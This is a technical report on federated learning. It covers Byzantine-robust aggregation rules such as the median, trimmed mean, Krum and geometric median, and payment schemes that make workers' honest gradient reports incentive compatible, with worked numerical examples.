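# Paying federated workers to report honest gradients: incentive-compatible payments and Byzantine-robust aggregation

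## Federated workers, bad updates and the idea of paying for honesty

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Phones, hospitals or firms each use their own records to compute a change to a shared model, then send that change to a central server, which combines the changes into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since the text people type and the photos they take make good training data but are often too private or too large to upload. This report uses "worker" for all participants, who are also known as clients, peers or miners.

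Federated learning keeps each worker's data private, so the server cannot tell how a worker computed its update. A worker that sends a wrong update can spoil the model for everybody. Researchers have tried two remedies. Robust aggregation changes how the server combines updates so that a few bad ones do little damage. A payment rule charges or rewards workers so that a bad update costs its sender more than it brings in.

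### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model performs on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of the same length that gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Training repeats that step many times. In FedSGD, the basic federated version, one round runs as follows.

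1. The server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to the workers.
2. Worker $k$ computes $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, the gradient of the loss on its own $s_k$ examples.
3. Worker $k$ sends the server a report $m_k$. An honest worker sends $m_k = g_k$.
4. The server averages the reports and moves the model: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{s_k}{s} m_k$, where $s$ is the total number of examples and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

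If every worker is honest, the weighted average in the last step equals the gradient over all the workers' data, so the server makes the same update it would make if it held the data itself.

Practical versions differ from this in two ways. A worker usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of its examples, so even an honest report is somewhat noisy. And in Federated Averaging, the variant that McMahan and colleagues recommended, each worker takes many steps on its own before it reports, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. They also stressed that one phone's data never represent the whole population. This heterogeneity makes honest gradients differ from worker to worker, and it causes most of the problems discussed below.

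### Fault, malice and self-interest

Some bad reports are accidental. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) lists sensor malfunctions and hardware bugs in cheap phones among the causes. Other bad reports come from attackers who want the model to fail. An attacker can corrupt its data before training starts, corrupt it again each round in response to the current model, or skip the computation and send an arbitrary vector.

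A self-interested worker may send a dishonest update without wanting the model to fail. A worker with unusual data may exaggerate its gradient to pull the shared model towards its own needs. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study firms that train together and then compete for the same customers, so that each gains when the others' models get worse. A worker may also want to save the cost of collecting data or computing on them.

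Theorists consider two idealised kinds of worker, Byzantine and rational. A Byzantine worker may send anything, even at its own expense. The name comes from a 1982 problem posed by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In the usual model, Byzantine workers also know the server's rule, see the honest reports and collude. A rational worker sends whatever maximises its own payoff, so a fine can deter it but not a Byzantine worker.

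Treating every self-interested worker as Byzantine is safe, because protection against the worst behavior also covers milder behavior, but the resulting guarantees are pessimistic. Dorner and colleagues point out that the best possible guarantees against Byzantine workers contain an error that depends on their share and does not shrink as more workers join. If most participants are merely selfish, guarantees this pessimistic might persuade a firm to train alone.

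### Combining reports so that a few cannot spoil the result

Plain averaging has no defence against a Byzantine worker. In 2017 Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server uses any fixed weighted sum of the reports, one Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector it chooses. The proof is one line of algebra in which the worker's report cancels everyone else's contribution and adds the vector it wants. For example, if four honest reports for some parameter sum to 14, a fifth worker that wants the average to be −100 sends −514.

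Robust rules replace the average, and the simplest ones treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the reports for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. For example, with five workers, one of them Byzantine, and a model with two parameters, the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest value for each parameter and averages the other three.

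| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest reports | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 3, 0, 4, 1 |
| Byzantine report | 100 | −50 |
| Average of the honest four | 3.5 | 2 |
| Average of all five | 22.8 | −8.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.33 | 1.33 |

Whatever the Byzantine worker sends for the first parameter, the median stays between 3 and 4 and the trimmed mean between 2.67 and 4.33. The worker can still shift both, by an amount that depends on how spread out the honest reports are. If the four honest workers had sent 3.4, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6, which also average 3.5, the median would have stayed at 3.5 and the trimmed mean between 3.47 and 3.53.

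The other two classic rules work on whole vectors. The geometric median is the point $z$ that minimises the sum of distances $\sum_k \lVert z - m_k \rVert$ to the reports. The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances, so each report pulls on it in proportion to its distance. Every report pulls equally hard on the geometric median, and corrupt reports can move it only a limited distance as long as they carry less than half the total weight.

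Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one report and uses it as the update. If up to $f$ of the $n$ workers are Byzantine, the server scores each report by the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and takes the report with the lowest score. The score leaves out distant reports because otherwise some Byzantine workers could send extreme vectors to drag the centre of all the reports far away, and another could place its report at that centre and have it selected. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$ and honest noise that is small compared with the gradient. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring reports, so it uses more of the honest workers' gradients.

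### How much error remains

Current theory compares these rules on one scale. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, say that a rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ workers who might be the honest ones,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average report in $S$. In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest reports. A smaller $\kappa$ is better, and no rule can get below $f/(n-2f)$.

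A small case shows why. Suppose one worker reports 10 and four report 0, with at most one Byzantine worker among the five. If the worker at 10 is Byzantine, the honest reports all agree, so their variance is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. If one of the workers at 0 is Byzantine instead, the server receives the same five numbers, so any such rule must still return 0. The honest average is now 2.5, so the squared error is 6.25, and the honest variance is 18.75. The ratio of squared error to variance is one third, which is $f/(n-2f)$ for $n=5$ and $f=1$.

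This minimum rises faster than the Byzantine share. With 20 workers it is 0.125 for two Byzantine workers, 0.33 for four and 2 for eight. Up to constant factors, the trimmed mean comes close to the minimum when $f$ is small. The coefficients of the two medians and of Krum stay near a constant however few Byzantine workers there are, since the median of a skewed set of numbers differs from their mean even when all of them are honest. *Fixing by Mixing* corrects this by having the server replace each report with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours before aggregating.

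Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum to Krum, but nobody had proved that MultiKrum is robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They also showed that when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, the version that averages $n-f$ reports has a coefficient at least four times the theoretical minimum.

An error in each round's update becomes an error in the final model. The standard analysis describes heterogeneity by two constants, $G$ and $B$: at every point, the variance of the honest workers' gradients is at most $G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2$, where $\nabla f$ is their average. $G$ measures the disagreement that persists even where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ measures how fast disagreement grows with the size of that gradient. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that training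 with a $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule approaches a point where the squared gradient is of order

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

and that in the worst case it gets no closer, however long training runs. Noise from random batches adds a similar term, which disappears if workers report a running average of their gradients (momentum). The part due to heterogeneity stays. Their lower bound uses an aggregation rule designed to err as much as $\kappa$ permits, so a particular rule may do better on particular data.

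Heterogeneity also lowers the fraction of Byzantine workers that any method can tolerate. The limit is one half when workers have identical data, but Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* that it falls to $1/(2+B^2)$, which is a third when $B=1$. As in the five-worker case, the same reports are consistent with two different sets of honest workers, and every model is bad for at least one of those sets.

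Robust aggregation can do worse than plain averaging even when nobody attacks. Ruan and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 17 honest workers whose data differed strongly, and every robust rule did noticeably worse than plain averaging. With four Byzantine workers, momentum narrowed the gap but did not close it. The problem also appears in the analysis of a newer training method. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) analyses an optimiser that orthogonalises momentum before each step, and its upper bound contains a heterogeneity term that no choice of step size or momentum removes.

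According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the coordinate-wise rules can also grow with the square root of the number of parameters, if one assumes only that the gradient's variance in any single direction is bounded. This growth is not visible in the $\kappa$ inequality because the variance on its right-hand side already sums over all the parameters.

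### Incentive compatibility, budget balance and participation

Robust aggregation works with whatever reports workers send. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that Leonid Hurwicz founded in 1960, studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people send better reports. A mechanism in Hurwicz's sense is a rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. In federated learning, the messages are the workers' reports, and the outcome is the trained model together with a list of payments. Following Chakarov and colleagues, let worker $i$'s payoff be $U_i = R_i(\theta) - p_i$, where $R_i(\theta)$ is the value of the final model $\theta$ to that worker and $p_i$ is the amount the worker pays, which is negative if the worker receives money.

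A worker's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is a best response. In the dominant-strategy form, honesty is best whatever the other workers do. In the weaker Bayesian form, honesty is best on average when the others are honest. The Bayesian form is easier to achieve, but it gives no guarantee once several workers misreport together, and the same mechanism may have a second equilibrium in which everybody lies.

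Most rules achieve honesty only approximately. A mechanism is ε-Bayesian incentive compatible if no worker can gain more than ε by deviating while the others are honest:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_i(\text{all honest})] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U_i(i \text{ deviates, others honest})] - \varepsilon .$$

The ε limits how much payoff a worker can gain by misreporting, but not how far its report can be from the truth. If the payoff changes little near the honest gradient, a large distortion may gain the worker only a little and still harm the model. Chakarov and colleagues therefore also require the worker's best response to be close to the honest gradient.

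Two further conditions are budget balance and the participation constraint. Budget balance means that the payments sum to zero, $\sum_i p_i = 0$, so the workers pay one another and the server neither gains nor loses. Otherwise, the server might keep the fines and so profit from finding fault, or need funds to subsidise honesty. The participation constraint requires that an honest worker expect to do at least as well by joining as by staying out and, usually, training on its own data. Dorner and colleagues meet this constraint with payments that cancel in expectation when everyone is honest.

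These conditions conflict. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, uses the example of deciding whether to build a bridge. In the Clarke-Groves mechanism, the bridge is built if people's stated values add up to more than its cost, and each person pays the cost minus everyone else's stated values. Reporting one's true value is a dominant strategy, but the payments may not cover the cost. If the bridge costs 100 and three people value it at 50, 40 and 30, they pay 30, 20 and 10, leaving a shortfall of 40. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by using the weaker Bayesian form of incentive compatibility, but some people would then rather not take part.

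### What the server cannot check

In the bridge mechanism, each person reports one number. A federated worker reports one number for every parameter. One of the small image networks that McMahan and colleagues trained in 2016 had 1,663,370 parameters, and by 2017 Blanchard and colleagues were already considering models with up to hundreds of billions. Only the worker can compute the true gradient, because it depends on data the server has agreed not to see. The server can't infer it from the other reports either. Honest gradients differ because workers have different data and each draws its own random batch, so a report that stands out may come from a cheat or from a hospital with unusual patients. Bareilles and colleagues note that malicious updates are hard to identify in so many dimensions, which gives an attacker many directions to choose from.

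To check a report directly, the server has to redo the work, which takes the worker's data and about as much computation as the original. A system that recomputed every report would lose the advantage of distributing the work. Some deployments also hide individual reports through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that Pillutla and colleagues build on. The server then learns only the sum of the workers' updates, so a payment rule has no basis for charging individual workers unless the protocol reveals more. Payments therefore have to depend on something the server can observe, such as the other workers' reports, the model's score on the server's own test data, or the recomputation of a few randomly chosen reports.

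## Working out what a worker gains by misreporting

A payment scheme deters a lie only if the worker loses more in payment by lying than it gains from the lie. A designer therefore first specifies what each worker wants and what it could send instead of its true gradient, then works out the gain from the most profitable lie.

### Motives and the reports that serve them

The payoff $U_i = R_i(\theta) - p_i$ does not specify the reward $R_i$. Chakarov and colleagues mostly let it rise as the worker's own loss $F_i(\theta)$ falls, so a worker cares only about how well the final model does on its own data. For rivals, they use a multiple of the other workers' average loss minus a multiple of the worker's own, so the reward also rises when the others' models get worse. Neither version includes the cost of computing a gradient. A designer who worries about idle workers has to subtract that cost,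 since a worker saves it by skipping the work. On a phone, the cost consists of energy, bandwidth and time (Zhang, Wei and Berry, 2021, *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*).

| Motive | Typical false report | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Its data are unusual | Its gradient times a factor above 1 | A model closer to its own optimum |
| The other workers are competitors | Its gradient plus noise or a fixed shift | Worse models for the others |
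| Computing is costly | Zero, or a copy of another report | A trained model without the work |
| Its data are private | Its gradient plus noise, or a gradient that leaves out some examples | Less exposure of its data |

The two kinds of false report in the last row are nearly the same. A gradient computed on a random subset of the examples equals the full gradient plus noise that averages to zero, so Dorner and colleagues treat moderate added noise as a way of hiding data. A server can't tell from a noisy report whether a hospital added the noise to protect privacy or to sabotage training.

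Theorists usually restrict the worker to reports of the form

$$m_i = a\,g_i + b\,\xi_i, \qquad a \ge 1,$$

where $\xi_i$ is random noise with mean zero. Chakarov and colleagues also allow reports that point in a different direction, provided their component along the true gradient is at least as long as the gradient itself. A guarantee proved for this list says nothing about a worker that sends zero, which needs $a = 0$. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, leave out factors below 1 because they weaken the worker's own influence on the model. That is a good reason only if computing costs the worker nothing.

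### Four workers and one parameter

Chakarov and colleagues illustrate amplification with four workers and a model that has a single parameter $x$. The workers' losses are

$$F_1 = x^2,\quad F_2 = (x-1)^2+1,\quad F_3 = 3(x-2)^2+2,\quad F_4 = (x-0.5)^2+3 .$$

Their optima are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and worker 3's loss rises three times as steeply as the others'. The honest gradients are $2x$, $2(x-1)$, $6(x-2)$ and $2(x-0.5)$. They sum to $12x - 15$, so training with plain averaging settles at $x = 1.25$. If worker 1 triples its gradient and sends $6x$ in every round, the sum becomes $16x - 15$ and training settles at $x = 0.9375$, closer to worker 1's optimum.

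| | Settles at | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, all honest | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 3.69 | 3.56 | 2.47 |
| Averaging, worker 1 triples | 0.9375 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 5.39 | 3.19 | 2.62 |
| Averaging, workers 1 and 3 triple | 1.39 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 3.11 | 3.80 | 2.50 |
| Median, all honest | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 6.69 | 3.06 | 2.84 |
| Median, worker 4 exaggerates | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 8.75 | 3.00 | 3.31 |

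Workers 2 and 4 also have optima below 1.25, so they benefit from worker 1's lie, and only worker 3 is worse off. Worker 1 can gain more by using a factor larger than three. With a factor $a$, training settles at $15/(2a+10)$, which is 0.5 for a factor of ten and approaches worker 1's optimum of 0 as $a$ grows. But if worker 3 retaliates by tripling its own gradient, worker 1's loss is 1.94, higher than if both had been honest. If both keep raising their factors together, the model approaches 1.5, the best value for the two of them alone, and workers 2 and 4 lose all influence.

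Free-riding tempts different workers. If worker 1 sends zero, the model settles at 1.5 and worker 1's loss rises sharply, from 1.56 to 2.25. If worker 2 sends zero, the model settles at 1.3 and worker 2's loss rises by less than 0.03, because its optimum is already near the consensus. Even a small saving in computation therefore makes sending zero worthwhile for worker 2.

If the server uses the median instead, it averages the middle two of the four reports. Near the point where training settles, worker 1's gradient is the highest and worker 3's the lowest, so the server averages the reports of workers 2 and 4, and training settles at 0.75. Worker 1 gains nothing by tripling its report, which is already the highest. Worker 4 can still gain by misreporting. If it always sends a number above worker 1's $2x$, the middle two reports become $2x$ and $2x-2$, and training settles at 0.5, which is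 worker 4's optimum. This lowers worker 4's loss by only 0.06 but raises worker 3's by 2.06.

The median also does worse than averaging when everybody is honest, with an average loss of 2.84 instead of 2.47. Averaging gives worker 3 extra weight because its loss is steep, which is right if the steepness is real. The median ignores steepness, so worker 1 gains nothing by faking it, but worker 3 gets no extra weight even when its steepness is real.

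### Amplification with more workers and noisy data

Zhang and colleagues describe amplification, in which worker $k$ multiplies its gradient by $\gamma$ in every round. The server then minimises an objective that gives worker $k$'s loss $\gamma$ times its proper weight. Setting $\gamma = 1$ is honest, and as $\gamma$ grows without limit, the result approaches training on the worker's data alone. A worker that can choose $\gamma$ freely can therefore gain more by staying and tampering than by leaving.

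A worker's best amplification factor depends on a trade-off. A worker with a small dataset has a noisy estimate of what it needs, so it benefits from the others' examples, but those examples also pull the model towards the others' needs. Zhang and colleagues bound both effects and find that workers with unusual data and many examples gain the most from amplifying. They also simulated two workers, one with 50 examples and one with 400. The worker with 50 had a best factor slightly above 1 when the two datasets were nearly alike, but an unlimited one when they differed strongly, despite having so few examples.

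Chen and Wang put numbers on the gain. In their setting, workers exchange models with their neighbours instead of using a server, and each wants the model $\theta$ to be close to the mean $\mu_i$ of its own data. If worker $i$ multiplies its gradient by $a$, training settles where $a(\theta-\mu_i) + \sum_{j\neq i}(\theta-\mu_j) = 0$. Let $N$ be the number of workers and $D$ the distance from $\mu_i$ to the overall mean. Their Lemma 1 states that, after enough rounds, the worker's squared error shrinks from $D^2$ to

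$$\left(\frac{N}{a+N-1}\right)^2 D^2,$$

while the average error over all workers rises by $\left(\frac{a-1}{a+N-1}\right)^2 D^2$.

With ten workers, a worker that doubles its gradient cuts its own error by 17%, and the average error rises by only $0.008\,D^2$. The rise is small because the worker's gain of $0.17\,D^2$ offsets most of the $0.26\,D^2$ that the other nine lose between them. Scaling by a larger factor raises the average error more. At $a=11$, the worker gains $0.75\,D^2$ and the others lose $3.25\,D^2$. With 100 workers, doubling cuts the worker's own error by just 2%, so it has to exaggerate much more to have the same effect.

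Noise gives a worker a reason to limit how much it amplifies its report, because amplifying the report also amplifies its noise. In a one-round version by Chakarov and colleagues, each worker sends a single noisy sample and wants the average of all reports to be close to its own mean. Suppose there are ten workers whose samples have variance 1, worker 1's mean is 2, and the overall mean is 1. If worker 1 reports honestly, its expected squared error is 1.1. Multiplying its sample by 4.8 minimizes the error, at 0.38. Worker 1 would need to know both means to calculate this factor, so a real worker could only approximate it.

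Chakarov and colleagues also analyze the case where every worker scales its report. Let $v$ be the variance of the workers' means around a common mean, and $v_0$ the variance of that common mean around zero. With many workers whose data are equally good, each multiplies its report by $1 + v/v_0$ in equilibrium. If $v = v_0$, every worker doubles its report and has twice the squared error it would have if all were honest. With few workers and noisy data, the equilibrium factor can fall below 1, because scaling down a report limits the effect of the worker's own noise. Chen and Wang's list of reports omits this case.

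The incentive to amplify also appeared when Chakarov and colleagues trained neural networks with three workers, one of which amplified its gradients. Without payments, amplifying benefited that worker on handwritten characters and Shakespeare text, and marginally on tweet sentiment. The effects were smaller when the server aggregated with the coordinate-wise median.

### Rules that leave nothing to gain

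Economists call a rule strategyproof if no worker can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others send. This is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, achieved without payments.

For a single number, the median of an odd number of reports is strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each worker has one favourite value and likes other values less the farther they lie from it on either side. As the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains, a worker whose favourite lies below the median changes nothing by lowering its report, and raising the report past the median moves the result away from its favourite. Similarly, training a one-parameter model with the median gradient of an odd number of workers settles at the median of their optima, where as many gradients push up as down, however steep the losses are. The worker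 whose gradient is the median can still make training get there sooner by sending a larger one.

In 1980 Hervé Moulin identified all the rules with this property. In the version that *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) gives, a rule that treats $n$ workers alike is strategyproof exactly when it has the form

$$\text{median}(m_1,\dots,m_n,\alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_n),$$

where the $\alpha$s are constants, known as phantom voters, that the server fixes in advance. A wider family, which *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) describes, also lets the result depend on which workers sent which reports, so a hospital with more patients could have more say.

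Worker 4 could exploit the mean of the middle two reports because that rule is not in Moulin's family. The server can fix this by adding a phantom, a fictitious fifth worker. If the phantom's optimum is 0.75, the median of the five optima is 0.75, and worker 4 can no longer lower it. But the server has to choose the phantom's optimum without seeing the data, and if it chose 0.9, the model would settle at 0.9.

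Trimmed means fail to be strategyproof for the same reason. Suppose four workers report 1, 3, 4 and 6 and a fifth wants the result to be 4.5. If it reports 4.5, the trimmed mean averages 3, 4 and 4.5 to give 3.83. If it reports 10, the trimmed mean averages 3, 4 and 6 to give 4.33. Krum is not strategyproof either, because a small change in one report can make its output jump from one report to another, whereas the output of every rule in Moulin's family changes continuously.

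Moulin's result depends on single-peaked preferences. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes that median rules stop being strategyproof once workers may have other preferences. The theorem doesn't cover a rival that wants everyone else's model to fail, or a worker whose loss has several separate local minima, as a neural network's loss can.

### Models with many parameters

With many parameters, the coordinate-wise median stays strategyproof if each worker wants the result to be as close as possible, in straight-line distance, to a favourite vector. This is because the squared distance is a sum over the parameters, and lying about one parameter doesn't help with another. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) shows that there are few alternatives among rules that treat workers alike, return any report on which all workers agree, shift by the same amount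 as the reports when all reports shift together, and limit each worker's influence. It proves that, in any number of dimensions, such a rule is strategyproof only if it picks a fixed rank (the median, say, or the second-lowest value) along each of a fixed set of perpendicular axes.

The coordinate-wise median can be a poor aggregate, though. In two dimensions, its total distance from the reports is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the minimum, according to *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (2025), and a simple argument extends this to a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For the network with 1,663,370 parameters that McMahan and colleagues trained, that factor is about 1,290, which is far too weak a guarantee to be useful, although actual losses may be much smaller. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021)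 gives a small example. If three workers want $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$. If those were gradients, training would stop, although every worker wants the model to move. Groups of workers can also gain by misreporting together, even though no worker can gain by doing so alone.

The geometric median avoids the zero in that example and returns $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$. Plain amplification doesn't work against it either. A report's pull on the median depends on its direction but not its distance, so, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) points out, moving a report straight away from the median leaves the median unchanged. Once training has settled, the geometric median of the gradients is zero, so amplifying a non-zero gradient moves it straight away from the median.

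A worker can gain by changing the direction of its report. In a three-worker example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one worker reports $(0,0)$, another reports a point extremely far to the right, and the third wants the result to be $(0, 3.46)$. Each report pulls on the geometric median with equal strength, so the pulls cancel only where their directions are a third of a turn apart. If the third worker reports honestly, the median is $(1, 1.73)$, a distance of 2 from its target. If it reports $(1, 3.46)$ instead, the median moves to $(1.5, 2.60)$ and the distance falls to 1.73. The worker gains by shifting its report towards the distant one, even though its target does not lie in that direction.

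The honest distance in this example is about 1.15 times the dishonest one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this ratio can be arbitrarily large. The worst cases require the other reports to lie almost on a line and the cheat's target to be placed very precisely, so they are unlikely to arise by chance.

The guarantee is better with many workers. Suppose the other reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, and let $\Lambda$ be the largest curvature of the average distance to the reports, measured at the median, divided by the smallest. As the number of workers grows, El-Mhamdi and colleagues' limit on the ratio approaches a value between $\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}}$ and $\Lambda$. If the curvature is the same in all directions, $\Lambda = 1$ and a worker gains nothing by lying. If $\Lambda = 4$, the limit is between 1.25 and 4. In a simulation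 with 500,000 two-dimensional reports and a coalition holding 1% of the votes, the coalition's gain grew as the distribution became more stretched.

A designer could estimate $\Lambda$ from the reports, but strategic workers distort the estimate. A worker gains most by shifting its report in the directions where the other workers' reports already differ most. This spreads the reports further in those directions and raises the gain from the next lie. Rescaling the space before taking the geometric median can remove the incentive to lie, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to compute the right scale.

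These results also assume that a worker most prefers an aggregate equal to its true gradient. In training, a worker cares about the final model, and when the current model is far from the worker's optimum, it would like the server to take a bigger step than its true gradient would produce. Strategyproofness in each round therefore does not guarantee honesty over a whole training run.

### Rivals have no reason to stop

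A worker that amplifies its gradient wants a good model for itself, which limits the damage it is willing to do. Dorner and colleagues remove this limit by studying competitors. Each worker estimates the same mean $\mu$ and receives the reward

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert\theta^j-\mu\rVert^2 - \lambda_i\lVert\theta^i-\mu\rVert^2 ,$$

so it gains from the others' errors and loses from its own, with $\lambda_i$ setting the balance. It may add noise or a shift to its report. The server returns the average of the reports, and each worker then corrects the average for its own lie, which it knows, and mixes the result with the estimate from its own data. The lie therefore harms everyone except the liar.

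The others can protect themselves only by relying more on their own data. Let $L$ be the expected squared error of a worker that uses its own data alone, and $B$ the error that the others' lies add to the average. Minimising Dorner and colleagues' formula for the worker's error gives the best weight on its own data,

$$\beta = \frac{B}{B + (1-1/N)L}.$$

Suppose there are ten workers and $L = 1$. When all are honest, each has an error of 0.1. If the other nine each add noise with variance 10, then $B = 0.9$, the best weight is one half, and the error rises to 0.55.

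However large $B$ is, $\beta$ stays below 1, so every worker still puts some weight on the average and any rival can still hurt that worker by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues conclude in Corollary 4.2 that the game has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no worker gains by deviating alone) in which all the distortions are finite. As the noise grows, each worker's error approaches what it would have been from training alone, and the benefit of collaborating disappears.

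The result covers a single round of estimating a mean, and real distortions can't be infinite. Even so, when Dorner and colleagues added moderate noise to the updates from a third of the participants in their neural network experiments, the model's loss rose by 0.042 on handwritten characters and, at a lower noise level, by 0.079 on tweets. Robust aggregation would reduce such damage without removing the motive to misreport, so Dorner and colleagues, like Chakarov and colleagues and Chen and Wang, add a charge that grows with the distortion.

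## Charging workers whose reports stand out

The server cannot see how much noise a worker added or by what factor it multiplied its gradient, but it can see which reports are unusual. Researchers have built three charges on that. Dorner and colleagues charge a worker for the distance between its report and the average report, Chakarov and colleagues for the length of its report, and Chen and Wang for a sudden change in its steps. The other workers receive the money, so the payments sum to zero. All three charges assume that workers value money and model quality on one scale, so that a charge of 0.1 cancels a gain of 0.1 in reward. (Where money cannot change hands, the server can return a noisier model to a suspicious worker instead.)

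### Distance from the average report

Dorner and colleagues charge each worker $C$ times the squared distance between its report and the average report $\bar m$, and divide each charge equally among the others. Worker $i$ therefore pays

$$p_i = C\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2 - \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j-\bar m\rVert^2 .$$

To find how large $C$ must be, consider the game in which $N$ rivals estimate the same mean and each wants the others' estimates to be wrong. Suppose worker $i$ adds noise of variance $\alpha^2$ to its report, while the others report honestly and trust the average.

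1. The average contains $1/N$ of the noise, so each other worker's squared error rises by $\alpha^2/N^2$. Worker $i$ knows its own noise and subtracts it, so it loses nothing, and its reward rises by $\alpha^2/N^2$.
2. Worker $i$'s report moves away from the average by $(N-1)/N$ of the noise, which raises its charge by $C(N-1)^2\alpha^2/N^2$.
3. The average also moves away from every other report by $1/N$ of the noise. The others pay more as a result, and worker $i$'s share of their charges rises by $C\alpha^2/N^2$.

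The net charge is therefore $C\,\frac{(N-1)^2-1}{N^2}\,\alpha^2$, and it exceeds the gain whenever

$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}.$$

For ten workers, the threshold for $C$ is 1/80, or 0.0125. At that value, noise of variance 10 earns a worker 0.1 in reward and costs it 0.1 in net charges. The threshold is 1/3 for three workers and about 0.0001 for a hundred. With two workers, no $C$ is large enough, because both reports are always equally far from their average and the charges therefore cancel.

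The threshold for $C$ doesn't depend on the amount of noise, so a $C$ above it makes any amount of noise unprofitable. It also doesn't depend on the weight the worker puts on its own model, because the noise doesn't harm that model. If the others rely partly on their own data, the noise hurts them less, so the worker gains less by lying. The same calculation applies if the worker adds a fixed shift instead of noise, provided the others don't shift their reports too.

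Dorner and colleagues conclude in Theorem 5.1 that honesty is a Nash equilibrium for any $C$ above the threshold. Honest workers pay nothing on average. They also do better by joining than by using only their own data if there are at least three workers and each puts a weight $\lambda_i$ of more than $N/(N-1)^2$ (0.12 for ten workers) on its own accuracy. Dishonest equilibria also exist, but Dorner and colleagues expect workers to have trouble coordinating on one. They also show that honesty gives the highest total reward of any equilibrium if every $\lambda_i$ is at least 1.

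### Distance charges over many rounds

In training, the server collects the charge in every round $t$, with a coefficient $C_t$. Theorem 6.1 covers this case for a loss with a single minimum whose curvature is at least $c_{\min}$ in every direction. Workers may add noise of size $\alpha_t^i$, which they choose in advance for every round, but may not shift or scale their gradients. Whatever the others do, worker $i$'s best response then satisfies

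$$\alpha_t^i \;\le\; \frac{8\,L_f L_U\,N}{C_t\,(N-2)\,c_{\min}\sqrt{T+\eta}} .$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $\eta$ is a constant in the learning-rate schedule, $L_f$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and $L_U$ bounds how fast the worker's reward changes with the losses. Doubling $C_t$ halves the noise that a rational worker might add. If the noise stays below $\epsilon$, the final model's excess loss is of order $(1+M+\epsilon^2)/(NT)$, plus a term of order $1/T^2$, where $M$ measures the noise in honest gradients. Training is then about as fast as with honest workers.

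Theorem 6.1 doesn't reduce the noise to zero, unlike the result for estimating a mean. In the mean game, both the gain and the charge grow with $\alpha^2$. Over many rounds, the proof can only limit the gain to a multiple of $\alpha$, which exceeds any given multiple of $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small enough. The proof therefore cannot rule out small lies, although they may not be profitable in practice.

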